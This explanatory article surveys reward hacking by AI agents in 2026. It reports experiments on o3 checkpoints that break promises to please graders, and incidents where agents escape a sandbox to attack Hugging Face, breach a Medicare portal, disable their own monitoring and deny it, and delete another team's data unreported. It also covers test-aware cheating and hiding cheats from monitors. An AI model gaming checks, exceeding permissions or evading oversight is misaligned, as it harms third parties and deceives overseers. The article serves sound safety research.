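The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described conflicts between those other parties, the degree to which the checkpoints favoured one over another changed much less. A general improvement in learning from documents would not easily explain that difference.

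Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
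| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the same 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing made little difference. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour much more. The model then kept its word, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Whether it behaved honestly therefore depended heavily on what it thought would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

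Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader too, so human feedback has the same problem. They suggest that safety training may teach a reward-seeking model what its graders reward without changing how it behaves in situations it treats as ungraded. They did not test this on the o3 checkpoints, but it would fit the difference in behaviour between chats and agentic tasks in Anthropic's experiment.

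Stronger evidence that training can cause reward-seeking comes from two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. In one set of short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's researchers had already noticed that Kimi seemed to adopt cheating less readily.

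The method wrongly indicated a slight preference for the grader in three of four sets of tasks when the researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please users, perhaps because that training had not worked very well. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding exercises, and they may not apply to the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

### Why a penalty for cheating can backfire

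A developer can use a monitor to catch cheating and take away reward. However, breaking a rule still increases expected reward when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, and *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows that a penalty can make concealed cheating more rewarding than open cheating. Suppose cheating gains 1 point and the penalty is 5. If the monitor catches 30 per cent of cheats, the expected penalty is 1.5 points, so cheating lowers expected reward. If the model learns to hide its cheating so well that the monitor catches only 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 points and cheating raises expected reward again.

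Hu, Ward and colleagues tried to remove this incentive in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). When their monitor flags a cheat, training stores what the model learns from it in separate parameters, which the researchers delete at the end. This prevented cheating, including some kinds the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

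### What agents did in 2026

As with the robot accidents, outsiders rarely know what reward the agent was trained on. The best evidence that the reward caused an incident would be a comparison with a similar agent trained without it. The experiments by Anthropic and Redwood allow such comparisons, but the incidents of 2026 generally don't.

The incident most closely connected to scoring was an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test system during a cybersecurity benchmark in July and attacked the company. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026),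 a Ukrainian report, adds that the agents were trying to find the benchmark's answers.

This was reward hacking in the broad sense, and it harmed an outside company. But a benchmark score is not necessarily a training reward. Earlier training on automatic rewards may well have taught these agents to pursue a score by any available means, a conjecture that could be tested by comparing them with a differently trained model.

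Another case came to light in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that the episode was similar to other misalignment it had reported, and that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such incidents. The damage was an overrun website, and any link to a training reward is speculation.

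On 16 September OpenAI published six further reports. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the models had tried to conceal mistakes, fabricated data or acted without permission during training or evaluation. These cases are useful warnings, but they did not involve products in ordinary use, because the models were unreleased, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

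By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, mostly from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest cases involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

The best-known case is the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent got into the portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". An agent might do this because it learned to finish tasks by any means or because it misunderstood what it had permission to do, and we can't tell which from the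 breach alone.

OpenAI itself has had trouble explaining some of these cases. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) described two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. If the company that chose the reward can't explain an agent's behaviour, outsiders should be cautious about attributing that behaviour to the reward.

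### What users report

Most of these incidents are known because a developer or research group investigated them. The evaluation organisation METR took 24 cases from public documents for its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and believes that most occurred in real use. Of the 24, 21 came from documents that Anthropic publishes about its own models, which probably has more to do with how much Anthropic discloses than with how badly its agents behave.

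Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model sorted the complaints by type and severity, but nobody has verified that the events happened as described.

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
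| Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| No rating | 27 | 0.7% |

The classifier could give a report several labels. It labelled only 217 reports, or 6 per cent, as reward hacking. The most common label was overeagerness, at 43.4 per cent, and 17.2 per cent of reports described destructive actions.

We might expect overeagerness from an agent whose reward depends on finishing the job, but an agent could also do too much because it misread a request. Users see what the agent did, not how the company trained it, so we can't determine the cause even from an accurate complaint. We also can't estimate the rate of harm from the collection, because people rarely post about an agent that did as they asked. The collection is most useful for finding cases worth investigating.

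### Do the newest models cheat less?

On 1 December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in safety tests. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

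| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The test also covers harm to third parties, so it is more relevant here than a test of coding tricks alone. In one run, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, without reporting the deletion.

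The differences between the top models are less certain than they look in the table, since the range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. It tests finished models, so we cannot tell from its figures whether human feedback, better automatic rewards or something else lowered the rates.

There does seem to have been real progress during 2026. Højmark and colleagues report that in June, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked. METR, the Institute and Gray Swan used different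 tests, so their results can't be compared directly. In Gray Swan's tests, Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5.

How often a model appears to cheat depends heavily on the test. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where the worst of 13 models scored 13.9 per cent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported early results from a harder benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. Opus 5.5 had also lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, behaviour that a test of cheating on tasks might not reveal.

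The same post gives a reason to be wary of low cheating rates in tests. In one task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days, tried only the most telling change of wording from an earlier post, and calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a model could behave well in a test it recognises and worse in real use.

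Some apparent cheating may also come from unclear rules. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess after being told that the test measured its own ability. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that meant relying on its own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five attempts and lost every game. Five games is a small sample, but users may get much better behaviour by spelling out the rule.

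Clear rules may not prevent cheating when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes teams of coding agents that were all instructed not to cheat on the tests. The agents rarely cheated when working alone, but a single accepted cheat was enough for cheating to spread through a team.
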